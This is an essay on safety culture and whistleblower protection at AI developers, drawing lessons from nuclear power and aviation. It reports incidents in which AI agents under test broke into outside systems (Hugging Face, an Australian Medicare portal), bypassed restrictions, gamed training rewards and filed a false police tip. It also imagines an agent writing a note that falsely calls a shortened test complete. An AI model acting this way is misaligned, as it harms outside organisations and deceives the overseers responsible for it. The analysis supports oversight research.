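The companies' policies changed after a dispute in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI relented after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

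OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised a process for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 protects only reports made inside the company or to the authorities, not public statements. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, has a public code of conduct that bans retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, but an AI model can be dangerous even if no one has violated the code.

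The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter controls on advanced AI, compared seven developers in its AI Safety Index of July 2025. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. When a policy is public, job applicants can see whether it covers dangers as well as lawbreaking, and former employees can say publicly whether the company follows it. Publishing a policy doesn't show that current staff trust it, and none of the seven had published anything like the staff interviews at the Millstone nuclear plant.

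Some of these promises may now have legal force. In California, a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a fine of up to $1 million. If the framework says the developer will survey staff every year and give the board each team's results, it has to do so. The NRC's confirmatory orders also make promises binding, but the NRC negotiates those promises first. An AI developer writes its framework alone, and its lawyers may well advise it to promise less.

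### Reporting one's own mistake

Suppose an engineer preparing a test of a model's hacking skills forgets to close a network connection. Overnight the model reaches a computer outside the company but does no damage. She discovers this in the morning, and nobody else knows. In European aviation, Article 16 would protect a mechanic who reported a similar mistake.

In California, the engineer would be protected only if her job made her a covered employee and she reasonably believed that what happened pointed to a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. If the company then fired her, it could argue that it did so because of the open connection, not her report. She could reply that the company would never have known about the connection if she had stayed silent, so it cannot prove that it would have fired her anyway. A judge might accept this, but she could hardly count on it when deciding whether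 to tell her manager.

None of the AI rules contains a just culture provision that would settle the matter in advance. Signatories to the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which may reassure a company's lawyers but does not protect the employee whose slip led to the incident. There is also no neutral body to receive reports, as NASA does in aviation. In Illinois, a developer must report critical safety incidents to the attorney general, the only official who can sue it for a fine. This is normal for a company, since nuclear companies also report events to the agency that can punish them. But an individual deciding whether to admit a mistake needs more protection, and for now she depends on whatever her employer has promised.

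### The older practices and their AI versions

| Practice | Nuclear or aviation form | AI form | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating what a good culture looks like | The NRC's nine traits, backed by inspections and a licence | Seven example indicators in the EU Code | Inspectors who see the daily work |
| Looking for a chilled work environment | NRC interviews and chilling effect letters | Staff surveys, as an example in the Code; in California, a factor for judges in retaliation cases | A duty on anyone outside the company to look |
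| Outside culture assessment | A third-party team when a plant falls into Column 4 | None; a yearly audit of compliance and internal controls in Illinois from 2028 | Staff interviews, and a regulator's say over who does the work |
| Ban on retaliation | Section 211 and the NRC's own regulation, for all workers | California and Illinois, for staff who work on risk; an indicator in the Code | Protection for contractors and other staff, and fines for retaliation |
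| Internal channel for concerns | Employee concerns programmes | Anonymous channels with monthly updates in California and, from 2027, Illinois | Outside checks on whether staff trust them |
| Reporting near misses | Compulsory in EU aviation, even without harm | Deception by a model in the three states; background information in the Code | Most events that harmed nobody |
| Protection for admitting a mistake | Article 16 in the EU; the FAA's waiver of penalties | None | A rule that separates honest error from gross negligence |

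## What the incidents of 2026 show about AI developers' practice

Between January and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training broke into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody is known to have been injured, so most of these events fall outside California's incident reporting rules. The public knows about them mainly because the companies published accounts and employees talked to journalists. These sources contain much less than an accident investigator would have, but they are enough to ask some of the usual questions: who noticed, whether anyone had given a warning and what became of it, how long outsiders waited to hear, and what the company changed.

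### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report OpenAI published five weeks later. The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. They also got into customer accounts at two other services, and into some of OpenAI's own systems.

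OpenAI's staff had twice noticed something wrong. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The people on call traced it to agents moving through the network, but they decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

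An investigator would care less about who made that decision than about what they knew. If the on-call staff had not heard what the other team saw in May, information had failed to pass between teams at OpenAI, as it had between two airlines, United and TWA. If they had heard, the investigator would next ask what rule they had for stopping a test and whether they expected trouble for delaying one.

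Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The Times saw the messages, which are stronger evidence of the warnings than recollections would be.

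On this account, the employees were free to speak. They took their concern to the top of the company, and its leaders cited the launch date in response. That points to a weak safety culture more than to a chilled work environment. As at Boeing, a ban on retaliation would have made little difference.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. He said that the company takes every concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers report. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve faster. The reply resembles the one Boeing's chief executive gave Congress about undue pressure, because the employees' complaint was about what happened after they had reached the right people. Some outside researchers dispute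 that OpenAI acts at once on the flaws they report. They told the Times that they had found flaws exposing employees' internal messages, and that OpenAI at first disregarded them.

The emails may look more prescient now than they did when the executives read them. Staff at a company this busy probably send many warnings, and outsiders have seen two that came true. Closer monitoring might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI got an alert in June and let the test continue.

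*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites five people who say staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. These employees were worried about theft by outsiders, including foreign governments, so they were not predicting the Hugging Face breach. Some of them also concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security.

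One of Reuters' sources said that in August, the month after the breach, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. If so, the company could have spared those engineers earlier, when staff who asked for better security still had to persuade others that the risk was real.

### How long it took to notice and to tell

Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. It retrieved some non-public data but no personal information, according to the government. Neither OpenAI nor Australia's security agencies noticed at the time. OpenAI found the break-in later, while reviewing billions of test and training runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*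 (2026) reconstructs the rest from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic models in the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of them |
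| An earlier Anthropic model in another break-in | January | August | Before it published the case |
| False tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October |

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am to an address Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it four days later. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports.

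Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September after speaking to Sam Altman. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

Albanese is right to criticize the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the break-in and its email. The company knew that its agent had entered a government system, and it reported this the way a hobbyist reports a bug. But the government then took nine days to tell its leaders, and without OpenAI's search it might never have learned of the break-in.

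A legal reporting deadline would have reduced only part of the delay. A rule like European aviation's, which allows 72 hours from awareness, would have cut the 29 days to three, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew. For Anthropic's break-ins, almost all the delay came before discovery. The companies kept records of what their agents did, but mostly nobody was reading them at the time.

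Albanese also said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face breach. Governments have the same reasons to keep prosecution available here as in aviation. But Australia knew about this break-in because OpenAI had gone looking and reported what it found, and lawyers at another developer might now advise against looking so hard. Dutch controllers faced the same conflict after the near miss in Amsterdam.

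The police in Philadelphia waited almost as long as Canberra to be told about an incident. On 18 July Anthropic had a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police 81 days later; CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the date. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wasted no detective's time, though not because of anything Anthropic did. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*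 (2026).

The tip was one of several cases in a report Anthropic published on 9 October. In most of them, a model that could not complete its task worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Some cases involved federal, state and local agency websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the agencies publicly because some of those affected had asked it not to (Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)).

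### How Anthropic searched its own records

OpenAI's public account prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own cybersecurity tests. The review began two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, and Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three cases of a model breaking into real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Unlike TWA's pilots, who never saw United's notice in 1974, Anthropic acted on a competitor's public account within days.

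The three cases began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, over whether the test machines had internet access. The models' instructions said the machines had no access, but they did, and neither company knew. A similar misunderstanding preceded the crash of TWA Flight 514.

Most of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests or training, some of them in tests meant to find out how dangerous a model is before release. Anthropic acknowledged that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and the staff at Chernobyl thought much the same about their test. The models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards that it adds for customers, so these tests needed more protection than ordinary use.

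Anthropic's first explanation of the break-ins did not last. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", blaming the way people had set up the tests more than any tendency of the models to act against people's intentions. It based this judgment on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

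Anthropic later reran parts of the tests with changes. Claude Mythos 5, the model whose conduct worried the company most, kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that suited the task. The company said it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what its models believed.

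Like INSAG's first account of Chernobyl, Anthropic's first account suited the designer, since a badly configured test reflects less badly on a model than recklessness does. Anthropic corrected its account within months, while INSAG took six years to make a similar correction. Anthropic also published a transcript so that others could check its analysis.

The later assessment also added a fourth case, the January one, which the first search had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent AI evaluator that was preparing to investigate. The prospect of outside review thus improved Anthropic's own search before METR had begun. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

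Anthropic also missed warnings, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated monitors flagged faulty training exercises, such as those in which a model could earn a reward by cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. By the spring, staff were producing exercises faster than the company could check them. Anthropic suspects that the faulty exercises contributed to the break-ins. As part of an effort that began in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but in that effort it overlooked tests run with outside partners, where all four break-ins took place.

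The dismissed flags resemble the alert at OpenAI in June. In both cases the monitoring worked but a person dismissed the warning, so another reporting channel would not help much. INSAG would probably have asked how many alerts each person had to judge, what they had been told about earlier ones, and whether anyone would thank them for stopping a test that turned out to be harmless.

### Stopped work and a shelved model

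Anthropic had twice delayed its own work before any of this became public. In February it discarded three days of training on a new model after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Bad publicity cannot explain these decisions, so they are useful evidence of the company's priorities. But Anthropic described them in August, when it had every reason to want to look careful, and nobody outside the company has checked its account.

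In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The drawback is that tests without the internet are less like the conditions in which customers use the model. Anthropic made the change after the false tip and the other cases in the October report, which fits the older pattern of fixing a fault after it has caused trouble.

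OpenAI made the most expensive decision at the end of September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. The decision is similar to a nuclear plant executive keeping a reactor shut because of a doubtful test result.

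However, OpenAI made the decision when it would have been very hard to do anything else. It had disclosed the Hugging Face breach two months earlier, state attorneys general were asking for documents, and Albanese had complained about the Medicare breach that same week. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A short delay is fine if OpenAI used it to fix the faults. But the two employees' emails are better evidence of how the company weighed safety against a launch when nobody outside was watching, and on that occasion it chose the launch. OpenAI's safety culture would inspire more confidence if the company shelved a model without outside pressure.

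OpenAI has also become more open. In September it introduced a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and published six reports. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 by 16 October, most about events in May or June. Under INSAG-15, this would count in the company's favour, although four months is a long time for other developers to wait for a warning.

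Critics can count the same cases against OpenAI. 杨 relays the Times' finding that OpenAI has had more such incidents than any other developer, and that experts consider some of them the most troubling. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo blamed poor security and careless training, but did not think other AI companies were much better. OpenAI may well have the worst record, but as with pilots' reports, the number of incidents depends partly on how hard people look, and OpenAI looked through billions of runs. Google and Meta have also disclosed escapes from tests. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have safer models, or it may never have searched its records, so a customer who chooses the company with the fewest published incidents could be choosing the one that searched least.

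### What outsiders can check

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025, a panel of experts graded seven developers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI were both explaining break-ins. The ranking may still have been right, since lower-ranked companies may have had worse incidents that aren't publicly known. But the graders worked mainly from published documents and the companies' own answers to questions, and they couldn't have learned from those how OpenAI's executives would reply to two worried employees.

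Staff surveys with separate results for each team would get closer, but no rule requires them. Even a good survey would leave a gap in all the evidence here, because when a manager acts on a warning, there is usually no incident and no story. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two ignored emails were typical of OpenAI or an exception among dozens that changed a plan. They also cannot tell how many employees at either company noticed something in the spring and kept it to themselves.

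METR's investigation of the four Anthropic break-ins should reveal more than any grade based on documents. According to Anthropic's description of the agreement, METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR's access is similar to Little Harbor's at Millstone, though METR is studying particular incidents and not the whole workplace.

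The main difference is that the restart of Millstone's reactors depended on the result. Anthropic made its own agreement with METR and had restarted its cybersecurity tests before it announced that the agreement was signed.

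## Which practices transfer to AI developers and which do not

The consultants' interviews at Millstone put pressure on the plant's owner because the NRC controlled whether the plant could restart. An AI developer that copied only the interviews would learn what was wrong but face little pressure to fix it. The other practices also depended on particular conditions, and AI developers meet some of these conditions far better than others.

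| Practice | What made it work | What AI developers have |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for raising concerns | Any worker could go to a regulator that had the power to make the company listen | Legal protection for some staff, and regulators with less power |
| Culture assessment | Assessors had free access to staff, and someone outside could insist on changes | The same methods, but no duty to use them or act on the results |
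| Just culture | People largely agreed on what a competent pilot or mechanic should do | Agreement about routine tasks, but not about whether a model is safe |
| Confidential reporting | The recipient could not punish anyone, and reports came from a very large workforce | No neutral recipient, and only a few companies |
| Peer review | Members shared a reputation without competing for customers, and a regulator and an insurer stood behind the reviewers | A shared reputation, but fierce competition |

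Protecting workers who raise concerns transfers best. Retaliation is much the same at an AI company as at a nuclear plant, and a legislature can ban it without understanding how AI models work. Lawmakers would mainly need to extend existing protections to all staff and contractors, and to reports of dangers where no rule has been broken.

Culture assessment needs no new science either, but developers have promised little of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, and eight got 10% or less for risk culture. xAI got 50% after writing that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. Such a survey would not reveal whether employees were afraid to speak up. The scores measure what companies wrote, not how they behave, but a company that has promised nothing is harder to hold to account.

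Just culture depends on a shared idea of competent work. Reason (1997) points out in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that airlines around the world fly similar aircraft and train their crews and engineers to very similar standards. An employer can therefore compare a mistake with what a colleague would have done. That comparison is harder to make for AI engineers, who have no licence or common training, but just culture would still work for routine tasks, such as closing a network connection before a test.

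Confidential reporting could start once somebody set up a neutral body to receive the reports. Peer review is the furthest from being workable, because the developers compete closely.

### One engineer and a shortened test

In a hypothetical case, an engineer who manages computing jobs at a large Californian developer sees in the logs on a Monday that testers spent only four of ten planned days checking whether a new model hides things from its monitors. A note to the executives describes the testing as complete, with no serious findings. The launch is on Thursday. In its published framework, the company promises "thorough testing" without giving a number of days.

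She tells her manager about her doubt, and he says that four days without a bad result is enough. If she persists and he punishes her, the law may not help. California's AI law does not protect her as a whistleblower because she doesn't work on risk. The state's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had broken its framework, but lawyers could argue for months about what "thorough" means. At a nuclear plant, she could take the same doubt to the resident inspector without naming a broken rule. Even full protection would save her job without stopping the launch.

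A culture assessment cannot help by Thursday, but assessors visiting in the spring could have examined an earlier launch, compared its planned and actual days of testing, and asked testers what happens to people who request more time. They might have found that shortened testing was normal. The assessment would not lead to changes if its only reader were the executive who sets the launch dates.

Under just culture, the company's response would depend on why the test stopped. If a colleague typed the wrong end date, he made an honest mistake, and the company should add a check. If the launch calendar never leaves more than four days for testing, the testers are like the mechanics who inspected tails from the floor, and punishing them would only hide the problem. If the head of product stopped the test knowing that the note would mislead the other executives, that was not an honest mistake,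 but the people who apply the company's rules on blame probably report to him.

Suppose AI had a confidential reporting system like NASA's, and an employee used it to report that her company had shortened a test before a launch. At NASA's pace, the analysts might not read her report until after the launch. They could remove her name, but if only one developer released a model that week and eight people knew about the test, her managers could guess who had written the report. It would be more useful later, if staff at three companies described shortened tests, because the analysts would see a pattern that nobody inside one company could.

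Peer reviewers from other developers would probably notice the gap between the plan and the logs, because they know how long such a test takes. Other chief executives would then hear about it, as nuclear chief executives do at INPO's yearly meeting. But INPO's teams came every two years, and this company might release several models between visits.

In every version, the people who want the launch still decide whether to delay it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) identify this problem in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters. They write that permission to raise a concern does not prevent the outcome, and that the organisation needs to have agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive, "rather than relitigating the issue each time".

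Their example of such an agreement comes from the technology industry itself. At large internet companies, managers and the site reliability engineers who keep services running agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. For example, a service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the company delays new features. Executives can often override the limit, but they must then go through an awkward review.

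An AI developer could likewise decide months ahead that no model launches before its ten days of testing are over, and that any executive who makes an exception must explain it in writing and sign it. The engineer would then only have to show the log. Kroll and colleagues warn that error budgets work partly because outages hurt the company itself. Where safety goes against a company's interests, they think someone outside the company has to enforce the commitment.

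Some industries go further and let any employee stop unsafe work. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, according to research discussed by Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They add that such a sailor cannot order a landing. An AI developer could similarly let any engineer delay a launch for a day while someone independent looks at the evidence.

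### What a regulator can withhold and what counts as an error

American AI developers have no operating licence to lose, but this is due to political choices, not anything about software. A legislature could create a licence or, as Demis Hassabis proposed, make testing a condition of release. Until the United States adopts something similar, practices that depend on a regulator's threat to deny or revoke permission will be weaker there.

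The lack of an agreed standard for what counts as an error is harder to deal with. European aviation authorities can list which occurrences people must report because they have investigated accidents for decades. Nobody has such a list for frontier AI, so a tester who sees a model do something odd may not know whether to report it.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a system that draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even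 if nobody suffered harm. The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Under this definition, the company's own claims set the standard. If the case for the engineer's model relied on ten days of testing, the shortened test would weaken that case. A developer could avoid reporting by claiming very little, so someone outside the company would have to decide what a case must cover. Ortega's proposal also applies only to models that the public can use, whereas most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests or training. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

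David Manheim, who studies risk and AI policy, argues in *Safety culture for AI is important but isn't going to be easy* that other safety measures depend on culture, because people who don't care about safety turn them into box-ticking. He sees the lack of agreement as an obstacle to building that culture. Safety cultures usually grow around agreed risks and routines such as checklists, but many AI risks are rare or have not yet occurred. Developers have also inherited habits from universities, where few researchers worry about harm from their work, and from start-ups that prize speed. Manheim suggests looking for future risks in advance, hiring people to attack the systems, and using audits, though he expects audits to help most at companies that already care about safety.

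The incidents of 2026 make part of his problem easier. Agents have now broken out of tests several times, so developers can build routines around a danger that already exists. For example, they could use a checklist, as pilots do, that includes checking that the test machine really has no internet access. Such routines will not reveal a danger that nobody has thought of, but they would give staff practice at stopping work for a safety reason.

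### Managers' choices and honest disagreement

Aviation's reporting systems mostly collect reports of slips by people at the controls. At an AI developer, many of the most important acts are managers' decisions about launch dates, staffing and how long to test. Silbey criticises safety culture programmes for concentrating on the attitudes of individuals, often those with the least authority. A developer could easily repeat this mistake by training its testers to report errors without also examining how managers set launch dates.

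The nuclear industry has tools for examining managers. NRC assessors can read bonus terms and budget minutes, and poor INPO grades embarrass chief executives in front of their peers. These tools transfer better to AI developers than forms for reporting slips do. A developer could also record each time a manager overrules a safety recommendation, along with the manager's reasons, so that a board member could compare those reasons with what happened.

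Many concerns at AI companies are disputed judgements, like the engineer's. Suppose the new model hides something at random moments, on average once in ten days of testing. A four-day test would have about a 67% chance of missing it, so her manager's clean result proves little. She is right that the short test was weaker, but he could reply that even the full ten-day test would have had about a 37% chance of missing the problem.

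Safety disputes in nuclear power and aviation were often no clearer than those in AI. A Boeing engineer thought that the repeated activation of MCAS was not a safety matter, and the NRC lets its staff object to a decision without alleging that anyone broke a rule. An AI developer could protect disagreement as the NRC does and require a written answer from someone who is not responsible for the launch date. Many objections will be wrong, so the developer could not stop work for every one and would have to agree in advance which ones stop a launch.

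### Few companies with much to hide

A pilot's report to NASA is hard to trace to its writer because NASA receives thousands each month. There are so few frontier AI developers that a detailed account of a training run could identify the company, the team and perhaps the writer. To protect the people who report, a reporting body could also accept reports from contractors, customers and outside testers, and wait for several similar reports before publishing anything. Waiting would delay warnings, so for urgent dangers the body would have to alert other developers at once and leave out most of the details.

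Trade secrecy is a bigger obstacle to peer review than the small number of companies. Hatz summarises research on American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI developers would face the same risk if visiting engineers saw how they train their models.

Many safety warnings don't contain secrets, though. Anthropic could tell its competitors that a test machine had internet access without revealing anything about how it trains Claude. Kroll and colleagues cite legal scholars who want intellectual property law to allow targeted disclosures about how AI systems behave. A reporting body could write the alerts itself, as NASA does, so that competitors never see the original report.

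Companies also fear that a written warning will become evidence in a lawsuit. Their lawyers might prefer that an engineer phone her manager instead of writing to her. Legislators could copy aviation and protect the report while leaving the underlying facts open to investigators. A court could not then use the engineer's message to prove that she had done something wrong, but it could still use logs to prove that the company had shortened a test. Broader immunity for the company would be a mistake, because the threat of liability is one of the few outside pressures on it.

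### Speed, harm to outsiders and AI agents

Safety culture changes more slowly than AI models do. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an American hospital group that reported far fewer serious safety events after eight years of work on its culture, though the post's author was not sure whether to believe the figures. Hospitals can also see directly when they have harmed a patient. A frontier developer might release many models in eight years, so an assessment of one launch would soon be out of date.

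Assessors' findings about the managers would last longer. If executives answer a request for more testing by citing the launch date, they will probably do so for the next model too. Short, frequent checks would suit AI developers better than a large study every two years. For example, an assessor could choose one recent launch each quarter and trace every safety objection to its outcome.

A pilot has an obvious reason to care about safety because she is on the aircraft, but when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, its developer's staff are unlikely to be among the patients. Boeing's designers were not aboard the 737 MAX either, and aviation's practices worked poorly there, which is a reason to take this difference seriously. Insurance and liability would make the developer bear more of the cost. Rapid notice to the victims would at least let them protect themselves, and would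 involve people with a strong interest in finding out what happened.

AI agents raise a problem that the older industries never had with their own staff. Suppose an agent stopped the ten-day test to free computers for another job, then wrote the note that called the testing complete. No employee made the mistake, so there is nobody to protect for admitting it, and no whistleblower law gives the agent duties or rights. Aviation researchers have begun to consider a related question. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* notes that just culture judges people by their "experience and training". If controllers work with AI they have not learned to use properly, responsibility shifts towards the organisation that should have trained them.

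The same reasoning would make the AI developer responsible for what it let the agent do. Unlike a person, an agent can leave a record of every command it ran. The developer should keep that record where the agent can't change it. It should also assign someone to read the record, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had records of break-ins that nobody examined for weeks or months. An engineer who set up the agent carelessly or dismissed its alerts should fall under the same rules on honest mistakes as anyone else.

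### Whether culture can prevent accidents in complex systems

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better attitudes would be enough in any industry of this kind. He developed normal accident theory after Three Mile Island, where four failures combined. Operators could easily have handled each one alone, but together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. *Accidents, Normal* identifies two properties that make such accidents inevitable, though rare: complexity, which means that parts interact in ways nobody anticipated, and tight coupling, which means that a failure spreads before anyone can understand and stop it.

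Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign some systems with the potential for catastrophe. After Fukushima, he warned again that even good regulation and close attention to warnings cannot rule out disaster (*Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2011).

The political scientist Scott Sagan reached a similarly gloomy view after studying accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. By Perrow's account, Sagan found that groups inside the military protected their own interests, so training was often ineffective and people failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons. Sagan also argued that backup devices can do more harm than good. He found that this view explained the cases better than high reliability theory, a rival that emphasises training, learning and a commitment to safety at every level. His evidence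 can be read another way, because a near miss might mean that the military's defences worked rather than that it was lucky.

Perrow's theory gives safety culture a larger role than its reputation suggests. He thought most accidents, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, were ordinary failures that people could have prevented. He attributed such accidents partly to pressure to produce and to investigators who blame the operator and look no further, both of which a good safety culture addresses.

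Dulac and colleagues, who are engineers, criticise both theories. High reliability theory came from studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people knew almost everything about the technology and safety rarely conflicted with other goals. A carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without losing much. AI developers have neither advantage, and the space shuttle is a closer match. NASA flew it with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems, and it had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it.

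Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the connections between parts. Air traffic control is safe partly because controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. An AI developer can similarly run dangerous tests on machines with no route to the internet. Perrow classed research firms as complex but loosely coupled, meaning they usually have time to notice trouble and stop. A developer gives up some of that time when it connects an agent to the outside world.

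This kind of engineering protects people even if the staff have poor attitudes, which is a strong reason to do it first. But culture is still necessary, because someone has to maintain the barriers and feel free to ask whether they are in place. Anthropic's test machines, for example, were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were not.

LessWrong users have argued about whether AI developers can learn from high-reliability industries at all. A 2023 post on the site argued that developers who plan to use today's AI to make later systems safe must be ready to pause, and should make this readiness one of their top three priorities. One commenter doubted that companies would build a safety culture unless regulators forced them to. Another preferred the example of chip designers, who often employ more people to look for faults than to create the design. A third described workers in a high-security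 virus laboratory who had passed a month of safety training but still put off changing the filters in their protective suits.

The February 2026 post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* was partly a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the "dumbest mistakes". Its author, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, explains that engineers who build a space probe know exactly what each part should do, understand why it works, and compare measurements with their predictions. Nobody can write such a specification for an AI that runs an innovative company by itself. But the author calls these practices "the bare minimum" for a system that has to work the first time, and so concludes that researchers must somehow find an equivalent.

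A commenter suggested starting with narrow goals, such as making a model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. The author replied that a car can be that reliable on a dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Another commenter pointed to Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify the outcomes they must avoid instead of everything the system should do.

The author is probably right that nobody can yet guarantee how a very capable AI will behave in new conditions. This is a much weaker objection to the practices compared here, because they concern what people tell one another. The engineer didn't need a theory of the model to see that a ten-day test had stopped after four days. Protected reporting can help a company act on what its staff already know, but they cannot use it to predict what a model will do next year.

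### The cost of copying nuclear regulation

Critics often cite nuclear power as an example of regulation that went too far. They argue that safety rules made reactors so slow and expensive to build that power companies burned more coal, and pollution from coal has killed far more people than reactors have. High interest rates and badly managed projects also raised the cost of reactors, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed. Congress and President Trump responded to this criticism by ordering the NRC to cut unnecessary burdens.

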